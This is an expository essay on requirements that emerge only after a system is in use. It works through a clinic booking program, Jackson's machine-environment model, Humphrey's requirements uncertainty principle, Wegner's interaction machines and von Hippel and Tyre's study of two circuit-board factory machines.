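# Requirements that emerge only when people use a system

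## Requirements, specifications and what can be missing before use

Requirements engineering is the branch of software development concerned with finding out what a system has to do and recording it so that other people can build and check the system. Practitioners have long disagreed about how much of this they can finish before the system exists. Some want a complete document first, because correcting finished code costs far more than correcting text. Others say that new requirements never stop coming, because people learn part of what they need by using the system. Berry, Lucena and colleagues, in *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, call this the field's current great debate and note that empirical studies support both sides. They suspect that the two camps mean different things by a missing requirement.

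A clinic keeps its appointments in a paper diary and hires a firm to replace the diary with a program. The firm's analyst interviews the practice manager and the two receptionists, then writes a document that everybody signs. It limits each fifteen-minute slot to one patient. The firm builds the program, tests it against the document and installs it. Within two days the receptionists are angry. Some patients regularly miss their appointments, so the receptionists had always pencilled a second name beside theirs in the paper diary. The program follows the document and rejects the second name.

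A *need* is the purpose or problem that a system exists to address. The clinic needs its doctors not to sit idle while sick people wait for a date. Different systems could meet the same need. This clinic double-books, while another might telephone patients the day before. A *requirement* is a condition a system must meet to serve the people who depend on it, whether or not anyone has written it down. "A receptionist can put two patients in one slot" was an unwritten requirement on that Monday. A *specification* is a written or formal statement of requirements that someone can check a system against.

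In *elicitation*, analysts find requirements by asking and observing. *Requirements Elicitation*, by Zowghi and Coulin, lists the usual sources: people with a stake in the system, existing systems and processes, and the documents about them. A *prototype* is a partial working version that developers build so that people can try it and react. *Deployment* is when people start to rely on the system for their real work.

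Many writers use "requirement" more narrowly. *The Anatomy of Software Requirements* (Meyer, Bruel and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a statement of a relevant property of a project, system or environment, where "relevant" means that some stakeholder is interested in the property. Under this definition, a condition that nobody has stated is a property but not yet a requirement. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) likewise reserves "requirement" for what the documents contain and uses "need" for what users and customers actually need. The narrower usage works well for managing documents but badly for asking what a document left out, because it makes "unwritten requirement" a contradiction in terms.

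The computer scientist Joseph Goguen held a more radical view, which Siddiqi and Shekaran (1996) describe in *Requirements Engineering*. He thought that requirements emerge from the interactions between users and analyst, rather than existing beforehand for the analyst to collect. He may well be right about some requirements, but assuming this of all of them would settle by definition how many existed before anyone looked, which should be settled by evidence.

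### How a program can meet its specification and still fail

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, worked out precisely how this happens. He separates the machine, meaning the computer and its program, from the environment in which people install it. Requirements concern the environment. A theatre wants never to sell the same seat twice (the opposite of what the clinic wants), and a lift passenger wants the car to come when she presses the button. The machine can act on the environment only through events that both share, such as a motor switching on or a key going down. Jackson uses "specification" in a restricted sense, for a description of what the machine must do at those shared events. Getting from there to the requirement takes a further ingredient, a set of assertions about how the environment behaves anyway. He writes the relation as

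E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the environment assertions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol between them means that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment.

In Jackson's lift, a sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car about a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car actually coasts 12 inches, the program still satisfies the specification S, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip as they get out.

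The clinic's failure has the same form. R is that no doctor sits idle while patients are waiting for an appointment date. S is that the program gives each slot to the first patient who asks and then closes it to others. S and E together imply R only if E includes the assertion that patients who book will come, which is false.

An instruction to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, has the same gap. The agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, usually gives it a very short specification that rests on many unstated assumptions. A practice manager who tells an agent to fill the empty slots in Thursday's schedule may find that it has booked patients into four doctors' lunch breaks.

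### What counts as an emergent requirement

An *emergent requirement* is a requirement first recognised after people have begun to use a working system. A prototype counts as a working system if people are doing something with it, but a drawing or a discussion does not. "Recognised" means that somebody with a say in what the system will do knows of the condition and knows that the system has to meet it. The receptionists had known about absent patients for years, but nobody had connected them with the program until it rejected the second name. The definition concerns only timing and leaves open whether use caused the requirement, exposed it, or merely coincided with its recognition.

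Some problems in the first weeks of a new system are programming errors, in which the system breaks its specification. If two receptionists at two screens can accidentally give one slot to two patients, the program has violated the signed document, and the remedy is to fix the code. In the same week, the clinic may also find that the program does not let staff double-book when they are allowed to. Jackson's example of a programming error is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. He contrasts it with failures in which the hardware and software both perform as specified but the result is still wrong, perhaps disastrously so.

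Other requirements are known before use but postponed. Suppose the clinic asked for text-message reminders and the firm promised them for the second release. A receptionist who complains in the first week that there are no reminders has not discovered a new requirement. Siddiqi and Shekaran observed in 1996 that competition was already pushing developers to deliberately limit the scope of each release, so any log of early complaints is likely to include many about postponed requirements. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (1995), a study of two new factory machines, von Hippel and Tyre set such cases aside before they analysed the true surprises.

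A change of mind unconnected with use is harder to separate from a requirement that emerges through use. For example, the manager visits a friend's practice and comes back wanting the doctors' names across the top of the screen instead of down the side. Davis and colleagues classify changes by whether critical needs, people's perceptions of those needs and the documented requirements have each changed. They call the reasons capricious when the document changes but the needs do not. The manager will say she needs the new layout, so a fair test is whether anyone the clinic serves or employs would be worse off if the firm refused.

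Sommerville (2008), in *Enduring and volatile requirements*, uses "emergent" in a different sense, for requirements that surface as the customer's understanding grows during development, which can happen before anyone uses the system. He calls requirements that result from introducing the system "consequential" and those that follow from changes in the organisation's environment "mutable". Both of these types can be emergent in the sense defined above.

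### Four ways a requirement can be absent

Von Hippel and Tyre asked where the information that would have prevented each surprise was while the engineers were designing. The users may have had it, the designers may have had it without using it, or it may not have existed until either the users or somebody else produced it later. These four possibilities correspond to four kinds of missing requirement, and the two factories had examples of all four, in unequal numbers.

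Double-booking at the clinic is an *unspoken requirement*, one that users already knew but did not tell the designers. The designers could have found it by asking, "What do you do about patients who don't come?" Von Hippel and Tyre's interviewees said that the information in their own cases would also have been easy to supply if anyone had thought to ask for it or volunteer it. But designers need to know what to ask. Zowghi and Coulin point out that a structured interview succeeds only if the interviewer has the right questions, and that a questionnaire gives no chance to pursue an unexpected answer.

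*Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract of a conference panel, lists four reasons why people do not share what they know: they withhold it for some advantage, do not realise its value, cannot put it into words, or do not know that they have it. The receptionists may have kept quiet because clinic policy forbids double-booking. Or the habit may have been too familiar to mention, just as the nurses and doctors in Kansas State University's *Discovering Requirements* take cubic centimetres for granted as the unit of volume. A morning spent beside the reception desk might reveal what a direct question does not, since the pencilled names were visible.

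An *unrecognised requirement* follows from facts that the designers had but whose relevance nobody noticed. The clinic's program identifies patients by surname and date of birth, and the analyst's notes mention a monthly session for families with twins. When the first pair arrives, the program treats them as one child. In Jackson's terms, the designers had E and S but did not notice that R no longer followed from them. Asking the receptionists more questions would have helped little, because the relevant fact was already in the notes. The firm had no reason to think about twins until a programmer chose surname and date of birth as the key. Von Hippel and Tyre stress that which facts about a workplace matter depends on the design, which engineers keep changing as they work. Systematic analysis or a trial with the clinic's real patient list could have caught the problem.

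Some weeks later the receptionists notice a list of cancelled appointments, which the firm had included for the auditors. They start using it to fill gaps with patients from the waiting list. Now they need the program to show, beside each gap, which waiting patients live close enough to come at an hour's notice. This is a *use-created requirement*, one that did not exist until users formed it while working with the system. In the paper diary, cancellations had been crossed-out lines, and nobody worked from them. Von Hippel and von Krogh argue that in informal problem solving people often discover a need and its solution together, as a "need–solution pair", without first having the problem in mind.

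Asking the receptionists in the week before installation could not have revealed this requirement, because they did not yet have an answer to give. An imaginative analyst might still have proposed the feature, and Zowghi and Coulin note that recent writers speak of inventing requirements during elicitation. But the proposal would have been a good guess about how the receptionists would come to work, and nobody could have confirmed it by asking them. Whether the wish was in some sense latent all along or was constructed by the work is a separate dispute. Jackson acknowledges part of this difficulty. He says that E has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and he concedes that a system's effects on human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict.

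In the spring the health authority changes how it pays clinics, and every booking must now carry a code for the reason for the visit. An *outside change* is a change in the system's surroundings that is made by people other than its users and brings a new requirement. Sommerville gives a similar example, in which a change in the funding of patient care may oblige a hospital to collect different information about treatment. The receptionists could not have told the analyst about the new code, but the authority might have, if its plans were far enough along. An analyst could therefore sometimes find a requirement of this kind by asking the right outsider at the right time. The requirement does not arise from use, since the code would have become compulsory even if nobody had used the program since Monday.

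### Why the difference matters

Each kind calls for a different remedy. A firm can spend more on interviews and observation to find unspoken requirements, and on analysis and realistic tests before release to find unrecognised ones. Neither approach does much about use-created requirements, so the firm has to give people something usable early and reserve money for revising it. Outside change calls for a design that is cheap to alter and someone who reads the health authority's circulars. The kinds also differ as evidence for the claim that nobody can write a complete specification in advance. Unspoken and unrecognised requirements show that writing one is difficult and expensive. Von Hippel and Tyre make a similar point about workplaces that stay the same, where designers can anticipate failures but doing so is expensive, and designers of nuclear power plants spend heavily on it. Outside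 change shows that a document complete today may be incomplete next year, but this has little to do with use. Only use-created requirements support the stronger claim that some requirements don't exist until people work with the system.

A long list of surprises after deployment is therefore weak evidence until someone has sorted it. Berry and colleagues separate requirements that a system's scope already implies from those that would change the scope. If a calculator adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, its scope implies a check that the divisor is not zero, because division fails without it. Adding exponentiation would make it a different calculator. They hold that developers can find the implied requirements before coding if they give the work enough time, but that the others often have to wait until users are trying some version. A later draft, reproduced in Berry's course slides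 *Software Requirements* (2025), reports that of 134 defect tickets filed after deployment in sixteen projects at one company, 96.3% came from missing requirements that the scope already implied. The share was almost the same in projects that specified everything first and in projects that worked in short cycles.

That number is striking but fragile. A single co-author, who had worked at the company, classified the tickets about ten years after she had last looked at them. On a preliminary test of the distinction she got 8 of 14 answers right, and then went over her mistakes with Berry. Co-authors who did not know the business agreed poorly with one another when they tried to classify the same tickets. Defect tickets are also a poor place to look for use-created requirements, since people file them when something breaks and may never file one for a new way of working they have just thought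 of. Finally, a requirement can be implied by the scope and still be hard to find in practice. The clinic's scope implied the correct handling of twins from the day the programmer chose the key, but nobody noticed until the clinic had to deal with a pair of twins.

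## The claim that requirements cannot be complete before use

The firm that built the clinic's program could have avoided some of its surprises by asking better questions. But several well-known software engineers have argued that no amount of asking is enough, because nobody can know all the requirements until people have used the system.

The usually quoted version of this claim comes from Watts Humphrey, a physicist who became an authority on how software teams work. His "requirements uncertainty principle", from *A Discipline for Software Engineering* (1995), says that when a software system is new, "the requirements will not be completely known until after the users have used it". *Humphrey's Requirements Uncertainty Principle* (2010) reproduces the surrounding passage, in which he says that poor requirements documents do not come from incompetent users or designers, and that design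 has to produce a workable solution to an ill-defined problem. He thinks no procedure can do that, but a rigorous and explicit design process can reveal the uncertainties and help to settle them as early as possible. The 2010 post calls the principle a cornerstone of Agile, the family of methods in which developers deliver small working pieces and revise them as users react. Humphrey's own conclusion is more conservative, and does not allow developers to skip the specification.

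In *Life cycle concept considered harmful*, McCracken and Jackson (1982) had already attacked the practice of running every project through the same fixed sequence of phases. (This is the Michael Jackson of the lift example.) According to a blogger's reading notes (nealtran1905, 2015), they argued that end users do not know all the requirements in advance and that their needs change during development, so a rigid sequence of phases leads to rigid thinking. They proposed prototyping, or a loop in which user and analyst implement, design, specify, redesign and implement again.

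In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) called deciding what to build the hardest part of making software. Clients usually do not know which questions need answers, and they have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. Even "make it work like our old manual system" is not a usable instruction, because nobody wants exactly that. Software also moves and reacts, which makes it hard to imagine from a description. Brooks argued that a client, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern product "completely, precisely, and correctly" before building and trying some versions of it. Organisations that write a specification, collect bids and have the winner build and install the system therefore wrongly assume that they can specify it in advance.

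Brooks requires less use than Humphrey does, because trying "some versions" could mean an afternoon with a prototype, whereas Humphrey's users must have used the system itself. The difference matters because Brooks's typical prototype performs the main tasks but ignores exceptions and invalid input. A prototype of the clinic's program would probably have exposed the double-booking but not the problem with the twins.

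In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, published the same year, David Parnas and Paul Clements give several reasons why no real project moves in orderly steps from complete requirements to finished code. Users seldom know exactly what they want and cannot express all they know. Many details come to light only during implementation. People can master only so much complexity, and outside events change the requirements anyway. Of these reasons, only the one about what users know could have much to do with use. The clinic's trouble with twins was a detail that came to light during implementation. Parnas and Clements advise designers to write the documents as if the orderly process had taken place, and to correct them as they learn, so that later readers get a clean account of the product. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, a paper on military procurement, Campbell (2010) describes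 how people under pressure to look certain settle open questions arbitrarily, producing a tidy document that hides the doubt. He wants authors to mark what is still open.

A second "uncertainty principle" often appears beside Humphrey's. Hadar Ziv, Debra Richardson and René Klösch wrote a technical report under that name in 1996, and Ziv (1997), in *Premises and Hypothesis*, restates its maxim: "Uncertainty is inherent and inevitable in software processes and products." He is referring to how confident developers are in their requirements, designs, code and tests. He proposes modeling that confidence with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked propositions in which evidence about one changes the probability of others. Redgate's *Some “Laws” of Software Development* turns the maxim into "Ziv's law", that nobody will ever fully understand the requirements. The original maxim fits Humphrey's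 claim much less well than this version does, since a specification could be complete while its writers still doubted it.

### Usually, never, or impossible

The weakest version of this claim is that specifications are usually incomplete, which hardly anyone disputes. PPI's *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021) even says that user requirements are "never complete", but it says so to warn against relying on users to identify them, and it then lists professional methods for identifying them properly. Better practice could make incomplete specifications less common.

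Humphrey's claim is stronger. It says that the requirements for any new system, though not necessarily for other systems, will be incomplete until people use it, however good the analysts are. Brooks's claim is of the same kind, even though he uses the word "impossible", because his reasons concern what clients can think of and imagine.

The strongest claim is that requirements cannot, even in principle, be complete before use, however well informed the user and however patient the analyst. Wegner (1997), a computer scientist at Brown University, says this can be proved mathematically for systems that interact with their surroundings, and that it explains why Brooks was right.

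Many failed projects support the claim that requirements are usually incomplete before use. They give little support to the claim that requirements are never complete before use, which needs a reason that also applies to well-run projects. They give no support to the claim that complete requirements are impossible before use.

### The argument in premises

None of these authors sets out the case for "never" in steps, but their remarks supply the parts:

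1. Users judge a system by its effect on their work.
2. That effect depends on more interactions between the system, the people and the workplace than anyone can list.
3. Using the system changes both the work and the user.

The conclusion is that nobody can state all the requirements of a new system before people use it.

The definition of a requirement implies almost directly that users judge a system by its effect on their work. Brooks makes the related point that even a perfect mathematical proof of a program's correctness establishes only that the program meets its specification. Sometimes, though, someone other than the user judges the system against a text, as when a laboratory certifies a device.

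Users' judgements also depend on price. Brooks recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s, repeated studies found that firms would not use ready-made payroll packages because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s the packages were widely used, although neither they nor the firms' needs had become much more uniform. The buyer of a $2 million computer in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program, but the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not, so he changed his payroll procedure to suit the package. Some of the specialised requirements were therefore ones that firms would give up to save money, and the same may be true of part of what looks like an endless supply of missing requirements.

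The second premise, that there are too many cases to list, is true. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a booking, such as whether the patient is new, is a child or needs an interpreter, give 1,048,576 combinations. But one rule can cover many cases without listing them. "No patient may have two appointments at the same time" covers every booking at the clinic. To show that there are too many cases to specify, the argument needs cases that no manageable set of rules can cover. Brooks gives a reason to expect such cases. He says physicists can hope to find simple laws underneath a complicated world, whereas much of the complexity in software comes from human institutions whose rules differ only because different people made them. He also admits exceptions, such as sorting and some kinds of differential equation, where a few parameters describe the whole problem.

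Analysts can also find more of these cases in advance than they usually do. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First*, describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same gateway, a device that decides whether to send a message over a secure line or an insecure one. One team used conventional methods. The other also described at least the security functions in a formal, mathematical language, which took about 25% more effort. The conventional team asked the customer about 40 questions, of which 8% (roughly three) concerned exceptional conditions. The formal team asked about 60, of which 14% (roughly eight) did. With only one team on each side and no record of faults in the results, the experiment cannot show which specification was better. It does show that a method can lead a team to ask questions, before anyone has used the system, that another competent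 team largely did not think to ask.

The third premise matters most, because only a change in the work or the user can produce a requirement that did not exist before. Brooks says that all successful software gets changed, chiefly because users who like it try it on cases beyond its original purpose and invent new uses. Campbell says that a newly deployed product often changes what users think they need and what they think is possible. Both men write from long experience and do not count cases. Von Hippel and Tyre did count them, and found surprises of this kind in the two factories they studied, along with others that the designers could have foreseen.

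If the premise is right, the word "until" in Humphrey's principle is also a problem, because it implies that requirements can be complete once people have used the system. Use reveals the effects this version has had in this workplace so far, but it will keep changing the work and producing new requirements, so the list is no more complete after a year than on the first day.

The argument gives good reason to expect gaps in the requirements wherever a system changes how people work, unless somebody happens to guess the change correctly. But the claim that requirements can never be complete before use depends on every new system changing how people work, and the argument does not establish that.

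### Wegner's attempt at a proof

Wegner reaches his conclusion without mentioning what users know. He begins with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1930s model of computation, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. All its input is on the tape before it starts, and nothing from outside reaches it while it runs. Wegner uses "algorithm" to mean a procedure of this closed kind. He then lets the machine receive and send messages while it runs, and calls the result an interaction machine. An airline reservation system is an example, because another passenger can always call, so its input is never complete.

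His reasoning goes as follows:

1. An interaction machine does not control what arrives next. Whatever finite record of its input somebody writes down, the environment can add to it, so a full account has to treat the possible inputs as infinite sequences.
2. Nobody can enumerate the infinite sequences of even two symbols, that is, put them in a list that eventually reaches each one. Given any such list, one can construct a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first symbol, from the second entry in its second symbol, and so on. That sequence is nowhere in the list.
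3. A logic is sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves all of them. If a sound and complete logic covered some subject, a machine could enumerate all the truths about it by working through the proofs.
4. What an interaction machine does depends on its input, so nobody can enumerate its possible computations either. Wegner infers that no sound and complete logic can describe them.

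He says developers should therefore give up complete specification and describe a system by its interfaces, one for each kind of use. For the airline, this means describing separately how travel agents, passengers, desk staff, flight attendants, accountants and system builders use the system. Wegner (1995) had already called the complete behaviour of such systems "inherently unspecifiable", but added that practical work does not need a complete specification.

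The replies mostly attack Wegner's companion claim that interaction machines can do things Turing machines cannot. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, imagine recording every keystroke entered into an interactive computer over its finite working life. An identical computer that started with the same program and read the recording would pass through the same states and give the same output. They also convert an ordinary Turing machine into one that keeps its memory between tasks by replacing every jump to the "halt" state with a jump back to the start. They concede that, in practice, a sealed computer cannot put out more information than it started with, while a connected one keeps taking more in.

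The recording of the inputs is a good answer to the question about computing power, but it is less useful to someone writing a specification, because it does not exist until the inputs have arrived.

The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students on a course, objects that Wegner neither defines interaction machines formally nor proves that they are more powerful than Turing machines. It adds that theorists already had formal treatments of endless input and of processes that exchange messages. The theory of ordinary algorithms is also incomplete, by Gödel's theorem, so incompleteness cannot distinguish interaction from algorithms. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, observe that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one, and Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, dismisses the dispute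 as a simple misunderstanding. Wegner maintained his position, and *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, which he wrote with Eberbach and Burgin, offers what it calls a new and simple proof that interaction machines are more powerful.

For requirements, the argument is weak where it infers that nobody can specify a system's behaviour because nobody can enumerate its possible behaviours. Wegner's simplest example, the "interactive identity machine", is a counterexample. It repeats every message it receives, forever. Its possible histories cannot be enumerated, yet one sentence specifies the machine completely: each output is the same as the input just received. Its builders don't need to predict which messages it will receive, which nobody could do.

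Even if Wegner were entirely right, it would not follow that users don't know what they want. The owner of the repeating machine knows exactly what she wants from it. Users may also not know what they want from a system that can be fully described. The whole behaviour of a heating timer with eight settings fits on a card, but its owner may discover only in the first cold week that she wants the bathroom warm before the kitchen. Use also fills the gap that Humphrey describes but not Wegner's, since the airline's possible inputs are still infinite after ten years of bookings.

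### Objections from practice

Kwan and Berry report a debate about why requirements change late. Many researchers think it is mostly because nobody worked out the details and the specification was full of errors, which cost about 200 times as much to fix after deployment as during requirements work. Programmers answer that changes would keep coming even after all the errors had gone. Neither position is a measurement, though Berry's later count of defect tickets favours the researchers, with the weaknesses already described.

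Kwan and Berry's evidence is a set of project histories. Among 25 NASA projects, one that spent only 4% of its development cost on initial study could overrun its budget by as much as 165%, while one that spent 23% could overrun by as little as 20%. Longer study may have produced better requirements or only better estimates, and Kwan and Berry suspect it did some of both.

Two of their cases look more impressive. Lihua Ou, who was writing a drawing program for Berry, planned two months for the requirements. Berry insisted on more, and she spent nearly five, writing eleven versions of a user's manual that served as the specification. She had allowed six months for design, coding and testing, plus a spare month, but they took about four, and she finished on time. In the other case, the analysts for a national power-plant control system twice ran out of money before building could start, and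 each time they revised the specification instead. The finished system kept to its budget but went live almost six months late, apparently for reasons that had little to do with the specification.

Specifying first succeeded in both cases, but neither system was entirely new. Berry was Ou's only customer, and he had used earlier prototypes of the same program. The third version of the power-plant specification assumed mature software that plants elsewhere had already used. Humphrey restricted his principle to new systems, and in both cases earlier users had already helped reveal some of the requirements.

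Jack Ganssle, who has spent more than 35 years working on embedded systems, the computers inside other machines, disagrees. In his 2010 column *I Desperately Need Stinkin' Requirements*, he writes that in his experience requirements don't change, or at least not as much as they do in web design. He allows for tweaks, extra features and the occasional upheaval. He says most of the changes engineers complain about come from poor requirements gathering, because teams start coding too early and few engineers have read even one book on the subject.

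He may well be right about many of his systems. A motor controller has to suit a motor, not people whose habits change after installation, so use changes its requirements much less. That explains why embedded systems are an exception, but the same reasoning does not apply to a system for a clinic's front desk. His evidence is also only his own memory, and after a failure almost any missing requirement looks like something somebody should have asked about. Others in the industry remember things differently. A column in the trade magazine Bits&Chips advises developers in many fields to accept that a system's full scope becomes clear only over time.

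The word "completely" also makes Humphrey's principle very easy to confirm, since a single forgotten requirement is enough, and almost impossible to refute. If the clinic used its program for a year and nobody discovered a new requirement, a defender could still say that the second year might be different, or that an appointment program was never really new. The popular version, which Redgate repeats as "Humphrey's law", says that users do not know what they want until they see working software. This version can be refuted, and the receptionists are a counterexample because they already knew that they wanted to double-book.

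It would be better to ask what share of a system's costly requirements emerges in use, and in which kinds of system, than to claim that requirements can never be complete before use. Humphrey's advice to settle uncertainties early is sensible whether or not a few of them always remain.

### A compiler, a payroll system and a spreadsheet

A compiler translates programs from the language people write into instructions a computer can execute. If the language has a published standard, a finite set of rules largely fixes in advance which programs are valid and what they must do, even though there are infinitely many valid programs. Programmers judge the compiler largely by whether it follows those rules, so a specification of the translation can be nearly complete before anybody runs the compiler. Programmers will still form opinions about its speed and confusing error messages in the first week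 of use. The standard may also owe a great deal to earlier use. Programmers had been writing C for well over a decade when its first official standard appeared in 1989. The designers of the language Ada worked from stated requirements instead, and Brooks thought this process had left it "perhaps over-rich".

An employer that replaces its payroll system also has years of use to draw on. Tax law and employment contracts determine most of the sums, and the employer can run both systems for the same month and compare every payslip. PPI recommends searching old applications for hidden requirements. This helps, but old code shows what the program does, not why. Campbell notes that some products keep obsolete functions and are hard to change because no one is sure why they do everything they do. Someone at the employer still has to find out whether an odd rounding rule reflects a union agreement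 or an old mistake. Most late surprises here will be unspoken or unrecognised requirements, or will follow from a change in tax law. Humphrey's principle applies to any new part of the system. If employees can now query their payslips online, for example, the payroll office may have work that it never had before.

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Accountants could have told its designers about paper ledgers and the tedium of recalculating a page when one figure changed. They could hardly have said what they would do once a change updated the whole sheet immediately, because they had never worked that way. Seven years later, Brooks called spreadsheets obvious in retrospect yet late to appear, and noted that whole books now explained how to use them for unexpected tasks. All three premises hold in this case, and Humphrey's principle looks correct.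 It is much less clear that the incomplete requirements did any harm. People bought VisiCalc and worked with it happily although nobody had a list of what they would eventually ask of a spreadsheet, and designers who waited for that list would never have finished.

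## What the first users of two factory machines discovered

Both machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied helped to attach large integrated circuits to circuit boards, a job that workers had previously done by hand. An earlier step puts a tiny dot of solder paste, which is about as thick as toothpaste, wherever a metal leg of a component will touch the board. The solder paste profiler scans the board with a laser and checks the position, amount and shape of every dot. The component placer is a robot arm with a camera that sets each component down so that every leg rests on its dot. An oven then melts the paste, which hardens into solid metal as the board cools.

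A large computer manufacturer had built both machines for its own factories. Separate engineering groups designed them, and each went first to a different factory. When the researchers began collecting data, the first profiler had been in service for 18 months and the first placer for two years. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997), a second paper on the same machines, describes the method. For each machine, the researchers interviewed the technician who ran it and the engineer mainly responsible for designing it, first separately and then together. The technician and engineer could consult logbooks and demonstrate what had gone wrong. Both researchers coded the answers and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

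They counted a problem if it appeared after installation, people thought it serious enough to repair, and somebody had found the cause. That gave 27 problems, 12 with the profiler and 15 with the placer. People had already known about five of them. For example, the placer was supposed to handle every board without extra setup, but the engineers could not manage this in time, and everybody agreed to leave it until after installation. The other 22 surprised both users and developers. One was that the placer could not pick up parts with tilted heat sinks on top, because its developers had not known that such parts existed.

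Because each of the 22 unexpected problems had a known cause, von Hippel and Tyre could count how many belonged to each of the four kinds of missing requirement.

| The information that would have prevented the problem | Kind of missing requirement | Profiler | Placer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| existed in the factory, but the designers did not know it | Unspoken | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| was known to the designers, but they did not use it | Unrecognised | 5 | 5 | 10 |
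| came later, from users working with the machine | Use-created | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| came later, from other people changing the surroundings | Outside change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 13 | 22 |

Existing information could therefore have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises, and for ten of those the designers had it in their own laboratory. Only five (23%) are the kind of surprise that must occur for Humphrey's principle to hold however good the designers are.

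### One problem of each kind

The placer's camera determines its position from metal patterns on the board, so the patterns have to stand out against the background. The factory had given the engineers sample boards that happened to be green, but it also processed light yellow ones, on which the camera sometimes failed. The factory workers knew that the colour varied but did not know that the engineers would be interested, and the engineers did not think to ask, so the requirement to handle different colours went unspoken.

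The engineers knew that the placer would press components onto solder paste, but in their laboratory they used adhesive tape instead, because real solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slipped sideways. The dabs of paste were mound-shaped and quite firm, so a leg that landed on the side of a mound slid off and pushed the whole component out of place. This requirement was unrecognised because the engineers knew about the paste but had not seen that its shape mattered.

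For each new board design, the operators typed in X and Y coordinates to tell the placer where every component went. Everyone, including the operators, assumed that they would correct positions the same way. Once the machine was running, the operators found that they had to make corrections very often and that retyping coordinates was cumbersome. They learned to use a command several layers down in a menu that moved a component by a given amount, then asked the engineers for an easier way to reach it. This was one of five cases of use-created requirements, and von Hippel (1995) points out in *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design* that in all five the machine was performing as originally specified.

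The last case began some months after the profiler was installed. Engineers working on another part of board production slightly thinned the solder mask, the plastic film on top of the boards, so that flux, which helps solder to bond, would go on more evenly. The profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable. It located the top of the board by reflecting a laser off the film, and more of the light now went through the thinner film and bounced off metal layers inside the board. This was an outside change, because other people had changed the boards and the profiler's users had not asked for anything new.

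### How running a machine exposes a problem

The engineers learned of all 22 surprises when somebody in the factory told them that, under certain conditions, the machine stopped working or did not do what the factory needed. Von Hippel and Tyre find this slightly puzzling, because a factory is more complicated than a laboratory, which should make problems harder to find. They explain it by what they call *interference finding*. When people bring together two complicated things, such as a new machine and a factory, mismatches between them produce obvious symptoms that somebody can trace to their causes.

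They borrow a comparison from the architect Christopher Alexander. To make a metal face perfectly flat, an engineer inks a steel block that is already flat and rubs the face against it. Ink sticks to the high spots, and the engineer grinds them down and tries again until none are left. He never has to predict where they are. Similarly, nobody at the factory had to predict that yellow boards would cause trouble, because the camera failed when one arrived.

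The comparison understates how hard factory problems are to diagnose, because an ink mark shows the engineer exactly where to grind, whereas a misplaced component shows only that something is wrong. Tyre and von Hippel found that the engineers could understand just 2 of the 27 problems without going to look. For all 27, they moved their work between laboratory and factory 61 times, although each move meant two to three hours of driving. They mainly observed, tested and tried things on 53 of the 61 visits, and worked out ideas with somebody else on only eight.

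The placer's users once complained that its placements were gradually drifting. Over the telephone, the engineer decided that they must be programming it wrongly, although they assured him that they were not. When he finally visited, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. The users could easily have checked the screws, but he had not asked them to because he believed that a sealant was holding the screws tight. The users watched where the components landed and had no clear idea of how the camera head should look. Another engineer moved between the factory and the laboratory seven times before she traced the profiler's drifting measurements to a worn coupling, although she had always known how to take the machine apart and recognise wear.

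Loose screws and worn couplings are mechanical faults rather than missing requirements, but a requirement can be just as hard to work out from a complaint. "It's not placing right" was a precise report to an operator who cared about thousandths of an inch, but to the engineer the problem could have had hundreds of causes. Operators noticed a symptom while using the machine, and usually somebody who understood the design had to go and see it before anyone knew what the machine needed to do differently.

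Interference finding also works only when people notice the symptom. If the profiler had passed a few bad boards and nobody had connected their later failure with it, the problem would not be among the 22. The researchers collected problems that users had recognised, so all of them had a visible symptom.

### Whether anyone had to run the machines

Von Hippel and Tyre then ask whether the engineers could have learned the same things without putting the machines into a factory. For the 15 problems whose causes already existed, they see two obstacles. The first is the number of things to check. A circuit board has a colour, shape, size, weight, chemical composition, flexibility and many other attributes. If 30 attributes of the board could each interact with 30 attributes of the machine, the engineers would have 900 pairs to consider. Even "colour" would have been too broad a category, since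 only a particular shade of yellow caused trouble.

The other obstacle, as with the clinic's twins, is that which facts matter depends on the design. Board colour became relevant only when the engineers decided to give the placer a vision system, and yellow in particular mattered only once they chose a camera and lighting that could not distinguish the metal patterns from a yellow background.

The two researchers list several ways to anticipate such problems, all of which cost money. A laboratory can simulate the factory more completely, just as airlines use flight simulators so accurate that time in them counts as flying time. Engineers can use fault trees to work backwards systematically from a failure to its possible causes. A firm can hire people who have seen similar machines fail, reuse parts that have already worked in the field, or build in enough margin that small variations do no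 harm. A firm that does not think these measures worth the money learns by doing by default.

Because the questions that matter depend on the design, there is good reason not to ask them all at the start of a project, but less reason to wait until the machine is in use. Once the engineers had chosen a camera that depended on contrast, they no longer had to consider 900 pairs and could have asked the factory what colours its boards were. A trial with real solder paste would probably have shown the components slipping. In both cases the engineers needed to check the facts again after making a design decision, which is cheaper than a failure on the production line. Some of the other 13 problems may have been much subtler.

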